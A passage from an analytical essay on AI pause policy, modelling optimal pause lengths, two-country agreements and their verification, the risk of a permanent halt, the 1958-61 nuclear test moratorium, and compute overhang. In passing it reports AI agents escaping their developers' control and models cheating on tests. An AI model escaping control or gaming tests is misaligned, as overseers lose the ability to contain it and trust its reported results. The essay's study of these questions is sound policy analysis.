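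The calculation counts only catastrophes caused by AI, so it does not establish that a surgical pause should use the entire lead. It leaves out the value of keeping part of the lead in reserve and what people lose by waiting. Each month removes less danger than the one before, so almost any steady loss from waiting will eventually outweigh the benefit of another month.

If the risk from other dangers is 50 percent a century, as Alexander guesses, the best pause in this scenario lasts about five years. After that, another month adds more danger from other causes than it removes from AI. Bostrom's formula, which instead counts deaths during the wait, gives about 3.4 years for the same starting risk and speed of safety research. Both are longer than the year or so Gan allows before a rival catches up, and much shorter than the decades some supporters of a halt have in mind.

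Slower safety research makes the best pause longer, up to a point. If research went at a tenth of the assumed speed, the calculation with Alexander's guess would give a best pause of about 27 years, and the chance of an AI catastrophe would still be 29 percent. This may be the best argument for a halt lasting decades, but it applies only when research is slow enough to need decades and still fast enough to be worth waiting for.

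### When two countries pause together

The calculations so far involve a single frontier. *Agreements Have a Clock* adds a second country that starts six months behind and whose safety research is half as productive. If both countries race, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere is 80 percent. These are the results if both pause and move the freed chips to safety research:

| Length of the joint pause | Chance of catastrophe |
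|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| 12 months | 27% |
| 24 months | 7% |
| 36 months | 2.3% |
| 48 months | 1.5% |

The first year of a pause removes 53 points of risk, the second about 20, the third less than 5 and the fourth less than 1. These figures assume that neither country cheats. According to the paper, the length of a pause also depends on the downsides of delay, which the table does not include.

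An agreement between the two countries reduces risk only slightly in the first year. If the leading country pauses alone for 12 months, the chance of catastrophe is 29 percent, compared with 27 percent if both pause. But the leader can't pause alone for longer without letting its rival overtake it. The main benefit of an agreement is that it makes a second year possible, which lowers the chance of catastrophe by another 20 percentage points.

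The low figures in *Agreements Have a Clock* also depend on its usual assumption that the danger from both countries ends as soon as one of them has AI that beats top experts. This could happen, for instance, if that country used its AI to defend the world against the other country's AI. If the second country instead continues development until it reaches the same level, a 24-month joint pause leaves a 79 percent chance of catastrophe.

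This figure is not comparable with the 80 percent for racing, which assumes that the danger ends when the first country finishes. If both countries' development runs to completion, racing carries a 99 percent chance of catastrophe, and the pause removes about 20 percentage points of that risk, compared with 73 under the first assumption. Two years of delay are still useful, but they are not nearly enough when the country with the weaker safety research also has to finish development.

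Sharing safety research could help. If the second country did as much safety research as the first during a two-year joint pause, the remaining risk would fall by another 39 percent, from about 7 percent to 4 percent, even with the optimistic assumption about how the danger ends. The second country's safety work matters more if development takes longer. With a takeoff of 36 months instead of 18, a three-year joint pause leaves a 10.3 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 2.3 percent. The country that is behind accounts for 8.9 of those 10.3 percentage points.

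### If safety research doesn't work

All of these results depend on how much safety research reduces the danger, and nobody has measured that. Researchers can count safety papers or show that a model cheats less often on a test, but they don't know how much either kind of progress lowers the chance of losing control of a much stronger model.

These estimates depend heavily on the assumed risk after a one-year pause. If that risk were 60 percent instead of 40, safety research would be less than half as productive as in the model, and a three-year pause would leave a 34 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 8.5 percent. Gan also tries ten different sets of assumptions about safety research, including slower progress and knowledge that goes out of date. In all ten, a one-year pause that moves the freed chips to safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe, by between 21 and 68 percentage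 points.

An early pause reduces risk overall as long as research is at least about 2 percent as productive as assumed, because the existing model is fairly safe at the start and waiting adds little danger. At that minimum, however, the reduction would be close to zero, and the pause would be hard to defend once its other drawbacks were counted.

If there is an even chance that safety research works as well as Gan assumes and an even chance that it achieves nothing, the average risk falls from 75 percent to 58 percent after one year and 47 percent after two. A third year lowers it only to 43 percent, and a fourth to 41 percent. By then, almost all of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that research achieves nothing, in which case more time doesn't help.

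If research really is useless, m is zero and the formula becomes

H(d) = A + w × d

Each month of pause then adds risk from the existing model and removes none. A growing chip supply could change this result by letting the lab get through the later, more dangerous stages faster. Without that effect, a one-year pause would raise the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 75.7 percent, and a ten-year pause to 81 percent.

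## Whether a halt could become permanent

All the calculations so far assume that development resumes after the pause. Some supporters of a pause wouldn't mind if it never did. Alexander's preferred plan, for example, includes the option to "fortify" a global pause so that it can last indefinitely. Others want only a temporary halt, and opponents warn that it could become permanent by accident.

### Barnett's argument

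In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett raised the worry that a halt could become permanent. He was unsure whether a brief pause would do more good than harm, but he thought an indefinite one would probably do more harm. He also thought that campaigning for a pause in general could make an indefinite one more likely.

He begins with past moratoria. Governments and scientists soon lifted some, such as the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research, but others became indefinite bans, such as those on human cloning and on editing genes that children would inherit. He also counts the 1958 halt to above-ground nuclear tests among the lasting bans, although it broke down before a treaty replaced it.

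Barnett then gives reasons to expect AI to join the second group. Many people fear that an AI could hide its intentions even under close examination, so a regulator that demanded strict proof of safety might wait decades or even centuries. People with other motives, such as fear of losing their jobs, could take over the campaign and keep the ban going. Governments might also keep postponing the restart because they expected it to bring a sudden jump in capabilities.

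His example of a short halt that grew longer is German nuclear power. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany's government announced a three-month moratorium, and the country went on to close all its reactors. But Germany had already passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, and the government had postponed the closures just a year before the accident. The moratorium revived an earlier policy, so it is weaker evidence that a temporary halt can create a permanent ban by itself.

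Barnett put the chance at 10 to 50 percent that society would impose legal restrictions on advanced AI that meet two conditions:

- They prevent advanced AI from spreading for more than ten years beyond the date when it would have spread without them.
- They have no fixed, predictable end date, though they need not last forever.

Barnett defined advanced AI as AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work for under $25 per hour of human-equivalent thinking. A halt that delayed such AI by 12 years would count toward his estimate if nobody had known the end date in advance. The estimate also includes bans that governments intend to be long from the start, so it isn't the chance that a temporary pause becomes permanent. He based it on personal judgment, without a calculation. He didn't find a halt lasting many centuries particularly plausible.

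Barnett then argues that a lasting ban would need ever wider control. Governments can't even stop small countries from becoming tax havens, and a country could gain far more by breaking an AI ban. Training would also keep getting cheaper. Barnett calculated from an estimate of the human brain's computation that it should eventually be possible to train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ operations, which cost around $1 million in 2023. MIRI's draft agreement sets its upper limit at the same number of operations, so if he is right, the limit alone would not prevent human-level AI permanently.

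The price of computing has halved about every two to three years since 1945. If it kept falling at that pace, a $1 million training run would cost $1,000 after about 25 years. Barnett also cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing needed for image recognition every nine months. If both trends continued, the same fall in cost would take about six years. Because algorithms are also harder to police than chips, he concludes that sustaining a halt for more than a few decades might plausibly require a global police state. He adds that such a state could create distrust that outlasts the halt, and gives the example of East Germans, who still vote differently from West Germans long after reunification.

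Barnett expects the benefits of extra research time to diminish as a pause continues, while lost prosperity, delayed cures and the intrusiveness of enforcement grow. He would rather governments require AI companies to carry liability insurance and hold licenses to deploy powerful systems.

### Replies to Barnett

The parts of this argument partly conflict, because if only a police state could maintain the ban and few countries would accept one, the ban is more likely to collapse than to become permanent. A commenter on the essay made nearly this point, calling global totalitarianism extremely unlikely because people and states would rather give up the pause. Barnett replied that about 26 percent of people already live in closed autocracies, and that some of the most powerful states of the twentieth century were totalitarian. His examples show that such governments can arise in single countries,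 but not that one could control the whole world, which a permanent ban would seem to require.

The same commenter thought most of the benefit of promoting a pause would come from outcomes other than an indefinite halt. Barnett did not much disagree, since he was arguing mainly against an indefinite halt. Another critic compared a moratorium to banning nuclear weapons tests while allowing laboratory work, so that experts could learn which forms of AI were safe and permit those. This critic thought it foolhardy not to build a stop button just because people might turn out not to need the extra time. That is a reason to build the button, but it doesn't address Barnett's worry that nobody would release it.

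Events since 2023 both weaken and strengthen the argument. Barnett thought the case for an AI catastrophe was too abstract to justify such drastic control, and he pointed to how well GPT-4 treated its users. OpenAI's escaped agents make the danger much less abstract. They also make it harder to imagine a regulator accepting a company's word that its next model is safe, so a halt, once begun, is more likely to be long.

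### Three moratoria

Barnett's historical premise is that some moratoria end quickly and others become lasting bans. His examples include two of the cases below and commercial whaling.

| Moratorium | Start | Stated term | Who decided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | July 1974 | Until scientists had assessed the hazards or found ways to contain them | Researchers, then the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) | Researchers agreed to resume most work in February 1975, and the NIH issued graded safety rules in June 1976 |
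| US funding for some gain-of-function research | October 2014 | Until the government adopted a new policy | The White House and federal health officials | Lifted in December 2017, with a review of each risky project |
| Commercial whaling | Agreed in July 1982, effective from the 1985/86 season | No end date, but a review by 1990 at the latest | Members of the International Whaling Commission | Still in force |

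In 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. These included experiments that might spread antibiotic resistance. Seven months later, at a conference in Asilomar, California, researchers agreed that most of the work could go ahead under precautions matched to the risk. The decision to resume was made largely by the scientists who had put off their own experiments. They could also learn from the safer experiments before attempting riskier ones, and the NIH later relaxed its rules as experience accumulated.

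Scientists doing gain-of-function research may make a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease in order to study how it might evolve. The US government stopped new funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS until it had a policy for reviewing the research. Writing the policy took three years, but didn't require the government to prove that the research was safe. In May 2025, a presidential order again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

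The whaling ban came closest to what Barnett fears. The Commission promised to reconsider it by 1990 using the best scientific advice. Its scientists developed a method for setting safe catches, which the Commission accepted in 1994, but members also wanted an inspection scheme and never agreed on one. By then many member governments opposed commercial whaling however plentiful the whales were, and they could block lifting the ban because that takes three quarters of the votes. The ban is still in place, but Norway, which had formally objected to it, resumed commercial whaling in 1993, and Japan left the Commission and resumed in 2019.

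These cases show that temporary halts don't always become permanent, and that a promised review doesn't guarantee that a halt will end. They are weak evidence of how often temporary halts become permanent. Even if the three were a random sample of many similar moratoria, one lasting ban in three would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 10 to 75 percent. In fact they are well-known cases, and they differ from AI in important ways. Whaling was a shrinking industry by 1982, so few countries lost much by giving it up. AI companies and their governments would have far more to gain from resuming. But an international AI treaty would probably look more like the whaling ban than like Asilomar. MIRI's draft treaty, for instance, includes regular reviews, but the ban stays in place unless both leading countries agree to change it.

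### Why people might keep saying "not yet"

Bostrom worries that a brief moratorium could become a "de facto permaban", or that governments could extend it indefinitely without ever making it permanent. One way this could happen is that leaders reach the launch date for superintelligence and decide to wait a little longer, then do the same on the next date. People often give far more weight to an immediate unpleasantness than to a distant one, as when a swimmer who has decided to swim hesitates at the edge of cold water.

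A halt could also continue indefinitely even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose healthy 40-year-olds are in charge and would like to launch superintelligence in 30 years, when they will be old and have less to lose. By then, a new group of 40-year-olds is in charge, and they also want to wait 30 years. If this keeps happening, superintelligence is never launched, even though each group acts sensibly from its own point of view.

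Bostrom's formula for the best delay doesn't have this problem as long as safety research goes to plan. If the formula gives a delay of four years, it will give three after a year of planned progress. But if the research achieves nothing in that year and people still expect it to succeed later, the formula gives four years again. A long series of extensions could therefore come from procrastination or from research that repeatedly falls short, and an outsider might struggle to tell which.

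Bostrom gives no probability for a permanent halt. He calls the ways a pause could backfire "many and quite plausible", but he expects competition between developers to prevent endless postponement in most circumstances. The danger of a permanent halt is low when only one leading company stops, because its pause ends once a competitor catches up. It is higher when a government imposes the halt, especially after a mass movement that stigmatizes the idea of superintelligence. A strictly enforced global ban carries the greatest danger, since development couldn't continue anywhere.

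Supporters of a global halt therefore face a trade-off. Public alarm may be the best way to get a treaty, but it could also make the treaty hard to lift. The better the treaty works, the less competitive pressure there will be to end it. Irving's proposed single-company pause has a similar limit, because it has a built-in end only if rivals don't join. If they do, the companies still have to agree on when to resume.

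### Whether lost investment would come back

A halt could also outlast the law that created it if nobody wanted to pay for the restart. In November 2026, wolajacy raised this worry and argued that only two basic forces drive AI forward. One is Moore's law, the long-run improvement in computer chips. The other is growing investment, which works much faster but depends on momentum, borrowing costs and market sentiment. According to wolajacy, AI progress no longer looks exponential once one accounts for the money spent.

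A pause would probably cause an "AI winter", a period of scarce funding, and leave Moore's law as the only source of progress, because investors are easily frightened. As an example, wolajacy mentions how markets reacted to the trouble around Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, which was minor compared with a halt to frontier AI.

Even if this is right, it predicts a slow restart more than a permanent halt. Suppose a pause cut investment in AI to a tenth. If the price of computing kept halving every two to three years, the remaining money would buy as much computing as before within seven to ten years. Better methods, which are not among wolajacy's two forces, would shorten that. If they also cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, AI developers could make up the loss in less than two years. Recovery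 could take far longer after a long halt that restricted research on methods and chips, because much of this progress would be lost.

Investors also returned after the AI winters that began in the mid-1970s and late 1980s, when funding fell sharply. During a halt, companies would still have paying customers for their existing models, which should keep some money flowing. Investors might lose little interest during a six-month pause with a known end date, but they would have much more reason to leave during an indefinite halt, because nobody could tell them when their money would start to earn a return.

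The fear of lost momentum also conflicts with the fear that chips will pile up during a pause and cause a sudden jump afterwards, because fewer chips accumulate if investors stop paying for data centers. Both problems could occur in different countries, or one after the other, but an opponent of pausing can't count both at full strength for the same pause.

### Expiry dates and reviews

Lawmakers who want a halt to stay temporary can give it a sunset clause, which ends the law on a set date unless they renew it. A review clause is weaker because it only obliges them to reconsider the law by a certain date, and the law stays in force if they can't agree. The whaling ban had only a review clause. With a sunset clause, its supporters would have had to win another vote to keep it.

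Sunset clauses don't guarantee an end either. In December 2015 the US Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that use embryos with deliberately altered inheritable genes. The ban was part of a one-year spending law, but Congress has kept renewing it. A routine renewal can get much less attention than the original decision.

Suppose a halt expires every two years unless a legislature renews it. If the chance of renewal is 80 percent each time, the halt has about a 13 percent chance of lasting 20 years. If the chance of renewal is 95 percent, that figure rises to 63 percent. A sunset clause therefore helps most to prevent a permanent halt when renewal is in doubt. Lawmakers could make renewal less certain by requiring a larger majority for each extension, or a new public report on what the previous term achieved.

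Anything that makes a halt easier to end also makes it easier to end too soon. A legislature might fail to renew the halt because of an unrelated dispute, when the safety work is only half done. One remedy is to decide in advance what happens when the halt expires, for example by licensing one limited step instead of lifting all restrictions. Bostrom thinks rules that allow development once it meets safety standards might in theory be better than an outright ban, but that sensible criteria would be hard to define precisely enough.

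Pressure from companies and governments would help to end a halt even without a sunset clause. AI companies would want to sell better models, and governments would want the tax revenue and military advantages. Barnett's comparison with tax havens also suggests that somebody will always be tempted to resume. But companies and governments would press just as hard when resuming was dangerous, so their pressure doesn't show that a halt has lasted long enough.

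### A delay that can end, and one that can't

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, KatjaGrace (2026) finds the fear of a permanent halt hard to understand. She compares it to a person on fire who doesn't want anyone to put out the flames, in case they can never get warm again. She argues that people probably won't forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters think. She thinks the risk of not restarting for an extremely long time is low, and that the stakes of regulating AI too much are tiny compared with those of regulating it too little. She also asks why people today should sacrifice so much to keep the decision from their successors, who will be just as able to make it.

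A calculation partly supports her. If governments had a 5 percent chance of lifting the halt each year, the halt would have an 8 percent chance of lasting 50 years and less than a 1 percent chance of lasting a century. For a halt to become permanent, the chance of lifting it has to shrink over time. If that chance started at 5 percent but fell by a tenth of its value every year, the halt would have about a 60 percent chance of never ending. Barnett thinks something like this could happen if people came to see a world without new technology as natural and desirable. So the disagreement is partly about whether later generations would still want the benefits of AI.

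It is also about how bad a permanent halt would be. Suppose a world that safely builds superintelligence has a value of 1, extinction has a value of 0, and a world that survives but never builds superintelligence has a value of v. Let A be the chance that AI causes extinction without a halt, B the chance if development resumes after one, and q the chance that the halt never ends. Ignoring the losses from a temporary delay, a halt is worthwhile when

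q < (A − B) / (1 − B − v)

The table uses invented inputs to show the highest acceptable value of q if a halt would lower the risk from AI to 5 percent.

| Risk without a halt | v = 0 (as bad as extinction) | v = 0.5 | v = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 11% | 33% |
| 20% | 16% | 33% | Any |
| 50% | 47% | Any | Any |

Two people who agree about all the risks can therefore disagree about the halt because they choose different values of v. Someone who dreads a future without superintelligence, as wolajacy does, would choose a low value. Someone who thinks people could live well without it for a very long time would choose a high value, and might accept a halt even if it was likely to be permanent.

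The choice depends largely on whose interests count. If only the remaining years of people alive today matter, Bostrom's life expectancies give v = 40/1,400, or about 0.03, which is close to the first column. Most of these people would die before a 50-year halt ended, so for them it would be nearly as bad as a permanent one, and the ability to restart later, which KatjaGrace points out, would help them little.

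If the survival of humanity matters most, a delay of 50 years does very little harm. By Barnett's account, the argument in Bostrom's 2003 paper would justify a delay of over ten million years to lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Barnett objects that this treats people alive today as replaceable and assumes that the civilization at the end of the delay would be just as good as one built now. He argues that if human values are so fragile that a small error in building AI could lose them, a very long delay could lose them too.

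His 10 to 50 percent estimate covers any open-ended delay of more than ten years, so it matters more to people who care mainly about the living. People who care mainly about humanity's long-term survival need to know the chance that development never resumes. That chance must be lower, but neither Barnett nor Bostrom estimates it.

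## How long an agreement to pause can hold

A halt can also end long before its members want it to. One country may cheat, or the agreement may weaken even if every country complies, because chips continue to accumulate and a secret restart would take less and less time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, November 2026) works out how fast this could happen.

### One country pausing alone

In the simplest version, the leading country stops and the follower carries on. The follower's own research closes the gap by a fixed amount, a, each month. Learning from the leader, for example by copying its methods, also closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap each month. A gap of G therefore shrinks by a + δG per month.

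Copying helps less as the follower gets closer, because it has less left to copy. If the gap is G₀ when the leader stops, then after t months it is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower catches up when this reaches zero, which takes

T = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a

Here u is the follower's progress from copying at the moment the leader stops, divided by its progress from its own research.

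A follower is six months behind if it would close the gap in six months at its current speed. If δ is 13.3 percent a month and u is 3.9, then T is ln(4.9)/0.133, or about 12 months. The follower covers 69 percent of the gap in the first six months and needs another six for the rest, so a leader with a six-month lead can stop for about a year before it falls behind.

The one-year figure is an assumption, though. Lifland and colleagues judged that the American lead was four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan infers from those two judgments that copying must account for about 80 percent of the follower's progress, but nobody has measured that share. A follower that copied nothing would catch up in six months.

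The leader could gain time by making copying harder. In a fuller version of the model, where research speeds up as AI improves, halving the rate of copying lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which is roughly the goal of chip controls, lengthens it to only 13.3 months. The leader could also slow down instead of stopping. It stays ahead if it progresses at least as fast as the follower's own research, which takes less than 1 percent of the leader's computing power in this scenario. But the gap could become so small that the leader would have no time to deal with a surprise.

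### Why the time to react shrinks

If both countries stop, the gap between them stays the same. The danger is that one restarts in secret. If the follower does, the leader has until the follower catches up to find out and restart its own program. The leader's response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart.

Gan assumes that each country's computing power doubles every six months, whether or not there is a pause. Because extra chips bring diminishing returns, research speed doubles only every 12 months. A secret program launched later in the pause therefore closes the same gap faster. It takes 12 months to catch up if it starts when the pause begins, 8.61 months if it starts a year later and 5.74 months if it starts two years later.

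An inspection system that is fast enough at the start of a pause can therefore become too slow later. Suppose the agreement requires inspectors to discover any restart within 12 months. The follower restarts a year into the pause, and the inspectors find out ten months later. They have met the standard, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before they found out. Officials who compared only the two countries' declared models would have had no warning, because the gap between those models hadn't changed.

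### Strong enough to deter, cheap enough to accept

To work out when both countries would keep to a deal, Gan gives each outcome a value on an invented scale. A country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly restarts and gets away with it gets 3.2, while its rival, still paused, gets 0.6. Gan bases these numbers on the assumptions that a country values survival at 1 and strategic control at 4, and that the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both race.

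Monitoring has to be strong enough to make cheating a bad bet. If the rival finds out in time, it restarts too, and both countries end up with the 1.0 they would get from racing. With a 32 percent chance of discovery in time, cheating is worth

0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5

which is no better than cooperating. The threat to restart is believable because a country that discovers cheating would rather race, for 1.0, than go on waiting, for 0.6.

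The burden of monitoring also has to be small enough for both countries to accept. Each gains 1.5 by pausing together instead of racing, so neither will accept inspections that take away more than that. As the catch-up time falls, inspectors have fewer months to reach the 32 percent, so they have to work harder each month.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time in months | Monthly chance of discovery needed | Monitoring cost per country |
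|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 3.1% | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 3.7% | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 4.4% | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 5.2% | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 6.5% | 1.80 |

The cost reaches 1.5 when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections. Before month 18.9, cooperation is possible but not certain, because both countries will race if each expects the other to.

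Deterring cheats is also much easier than catching them. A government that cheated anyway, perhaps because it valued control more than Gan assumes, would get away with it 68 percent of the time. Even if both countries spent the whole 1.5 on monitoring from the start, inspectors would discover a secret restart in time in only 49 percent of cases. Near-certain detection would cost more than these countries would pay.

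### What moves the date

The 18.9 months depends heavily on the assumptions. The next table changes one at a time, for an agreement scheduled to last 36 months.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring at half the cost | 31.8 |
| Monitoring at double the cost | Can't start |
| One month needed to restart after a discovery | 14.8 |
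| Two months needed to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing | Can't start |

If monitoring cost half as much, the schedule would set the limit. After month 31.8, too little of the pause would remain for a follower that secretly restarted to catch up before the leader resumed. If monitoring cost twice as much, the required amount would be too expensive on the first day. Governments could lower the cost by developing inspection methods before they need them. The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its AI talks with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement.

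An agreement can last longer if the follower also agrees to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors check that it does, because this makes the pause worth more. In Gan's simulations, matching the leader's safety research removes about a third of the risk that remains with a three-year joint pause. Applying the same cut to the 10 percent risk in the example raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting, and both countries are willing to pay more for monitoring. The agreement still lasts longer than before if checking the safety work adds less than 27 percent to the cost of monitoring.

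An agreement between near equals is harder to keep. A follower that is six months behind but has the leader's computing power needs only 4.4 months to catch up by its own research. If the countries are exactly level, any secret progress immediately puts the country that cheats ahead, so how long the agreement can hold depends on how big a lead has to be to matter. If a lead has to equal the progress made in the first 12 months of a full-speed takeoff, the agreement can hold until month 12.4. If six months' worth is enough, the agreement can't start at the baseline cost. A country without the lead it would need to pause alone therefore needs an agreement most, but would also find one hardest to keep.

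### What this means for a five-year pause

Plan A's second pause lasts about five years, more than three times as long as the baseline agreement can hold. Scheduling a longer pause doesn't make the agreement hold longer, because the catch-up time depends on how long the pause has already lasted. If Gan's equations continue to apply, the catch-up time falls to about 3.5 months after three years, 2.0 months after four and 1.1 months after five. Halving the cost of monitoring would then support a long pause until about month 37, and adding matched safety research would extend that to about month 42. Cheaper monitoring alone could sustain the pause for almost the whole five years only if it cost about a sixth of the baseline.

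These figures assume that the follower can secretly restart its entire normal research program, which Plan A's inspections are meant to prevent. Suppose a country normally uses half its chips for capability research, and Plan A's inspectors would miss only 1.5 percent of its chips. If it uses all the hidden chips for secret research, the program has 3 percent of its usual computing power and runs at about 17 percent of its usual speed. By the same equations, the agreement could then hold until about month 49, even with monitoring at its baseline cost. In this example, finding the chips matters more than halving the cost of inspections.

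The window shrinks in the model only because computing power grows, so if Plan A's control of the chip supply stopped that growth, only better methods would still shrink the window. Lifland and colleagues expect a long agreement to leave a lot of computing power unused, and propose "mutually assured compute destruction" to deal with it. Each country would put its newest chips where the other could destroy them if the deal collapsed, which would make cheating much less attractive.

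Pause lengths in Gan's simulations and Plan A aren't exactly comparable, because Plan A's long pause comes at a much higher level of capability. Negotiators who doubted that an agreement could last five years could schedule an earlier restart, or require inspectors to work faster as the pause went on. In Gan's simulations, the first two years of a joint pause remove most of the risk, so an agreement that held for only two years could still be very useful.

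### How far to trust the dates

The values in the game are invented, and changing them can affect more than the date. Gan also tries the risks from the simulations, in which racing is twice as dangerous as in the example and a three-year joint pause is much safer. Racing is then so dangerous at first that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating, so its threat to restart is not credible. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. If full-speed development carries a risk of 25 percent instead of 75, the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement lasts about three days.

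The example also assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond to a secret restart by the leader, although the leader's chips accumulate too. If that response time shrinks in the same way, and a restart by the leader becomes decisive after 12 months' worth of full-speed progress, the agreement holds only until month 12.4.

The follower also may not gain much by cheating. Once it passes the leader it has nobody to copy, and its own research is only about 13 percent as fast as the leader's at the same level. Even if the follower restarts on the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months, the leader is still the first to reach AI that beats top experts, in month 39.6. The follower benefits only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the better AI has military uses. If only finishing first matters, the follower has little reason to cheat, and the inspectors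 should worry more about the leader.

The model leaves out false alarms, renegotiation and the secrets that inspectors might learn. It also leaves out repeated renewals, which could make cooperation easier because a country that broke one agreement could lose later ones. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust than any of the dates, since it assumes only that the frontier stays frozen while the stock of chips grows.

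### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union once stopped testing nuclear weapons for nearly three years, without a treaty or inspectors. According to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003), the lead-up began in March 1958, when the Soviet Union announced a halt. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to study whether countries could detect each other's tests. They concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts would pick up 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons.

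The US president, Dwight Eisenhower, responded the next day in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958). He offered to stop US testing for a year from the start of negotiations unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. The United States would then renew the halt one year at a time if an inspection system was working and talks on wider arms control were making progress. All three countries hurried through tests before negotiations opened on 31 October.

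The Soviet Union kept testing into November 1958. In *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), Eisenhower said that this released the United States from its offer, but that it would still not resume testing for the time being. In 1959 the United States and Britain extended their halt to the end of the year, and Time reported that the Soviet Union had promised not to test until another country did. Eisenhower then let the American commitment lapse. His *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) promised only to give notice before any new test, and said that weapons research would continue in the laboratories. For its last 20 months, the moratorium depended on each government separately deciding not to test first.

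Meanwhile the negotiators argued about inspections. In 1960 the Americans and British wanted about 20 a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered three. American officials didn't expect to catch every violation. According to the secretary of state, Eisenhower wanted only "a reasonable level of deterrence", which is also the standard in Gan's game. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the country was, a drawback that Gan's monitoring costs don't include.

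The moratorium ended during a crisis over Berlin, while both militaries were pressing their governments to resume testing. The Soviet Union announced on 31 August 1961 that it would test again, and did so the next day. In the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), President Kennedy said the Soviet Union had prepared secretly for many months and then carried out more than 40 tests in two months. These included the largest nuclear explosion in history.

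The United States was slower to resume testing. It held a small underground test on 15 September but did not begin atmospheric tests until 25 April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet restart. Burr and Montford count more than 200 tests by the two sides in 1961 and 1962. The three nuclear powers had held 231 atmospheric tests in the six years before the moratorium.

Kennedy said the United States couldn't have stayed ready because top scientists wouldn't concentrate on preparing an experiment that might never take place, and large laboratories couldn't remain on standby in case another country broke its word. An AI pause could have the same problem. In Gan's example, each month that a country needs to restart shortens the agreement by about four months. AI companies would probably restart faster than the weapons laboratories, though, because they would still be running their existing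 models for customers.

In *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*, Kennedy (1963) ruled out another indefinite moratorium. The treaty that the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground, where they were hardest to verify. An AI treaty might similarly last longer if it covered huge training runs and left out small experiments that inspectors could easily miss. But it would then leave out much of the research that makes later training runs cheaper.

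The comparison with AI is poor in other ways. American sensors detected the first Soviet explosion almost immediately, but a secret training run would give off no comparable signal. Both sides already had large nuclear arsenals in 1961, and Kennedy said that the Soviet tests had not by themselves given the Soviet Union superiority. The United States could therefore respond eight months late without falling behind. In Gan's example, a leader that took eight months to respond after two years of pausing would already be behind, and the rival might be using its new AI to speed up its research further.

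The capacity to test bombs also had no commercial use, whereas AI companies would keep buying chips to serve their customers during a pause. The capacity to break an agreement would therefore grow faster for AI than it did for nuclear testing. But the testing moratorium lasted 34 months without inspectors, longer than Gan's baseline agreement lasts with them, partly because American officials repeatedly put off new tests for fear of how other countries would react. Gan's payoffs don't include such a penalty for resuming first.

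## What happens if development resumes suddenly

AI companies that restart after an agreement breaks down will have more chips and better ways to use them than when they stopped, so they may be able to advance much faster than before the pause. Opponents of pausing have warned about this surplus, known as an overhang, since 2023. It could cancel much of the benefit of waiting, though in some circumstances it could also make the restart safer.

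### How an overhang builds up

If computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a lab with 100,000 chips when the pause begins has the equivalent of 400,000 a year later. During the pause, it uses them to serve customers. If the lab normally uses half its chips to make stronger models, it can return half to capability research when the pause ends, which then has four times as much computing power as before and goes twice as fast.

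In Gan's scenario, the 18-month takeoff then takes 11.2 months, so a 12-month pause delays its end by only 5.2 months. The table applies the same equations to longer pauses.

| Length of pause | Time the takeoff takes afterwards | Delay at the end of the takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | None |
| 12 months | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 36 months | 3.6 months | 21.6 months |
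| 60 months | 1.0 month | 43.0 months |

The equations probably don't hold for the last row, since researchers would need time to train and test each model no matter how many chips they had. But a long pause could clearly leave people with very little time to react once it ended.

Better methods found during a pause can add to the overhang, but Gan's scenario leaves them out. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with publicly known designs and data sets from each year between 2019 and 2025. They found that better data had cut the computing needed for a given performance by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. Their models were far smaller than frontier models, so the proportions may differ at the frontier. Still, a lab can collect and clean data during a pause without training anything. If all chips serve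 customers during the pause, companies could also generate training data early and save it for later, which Lifland and colleagues consider one of the main weaknesses of that kind of pause.

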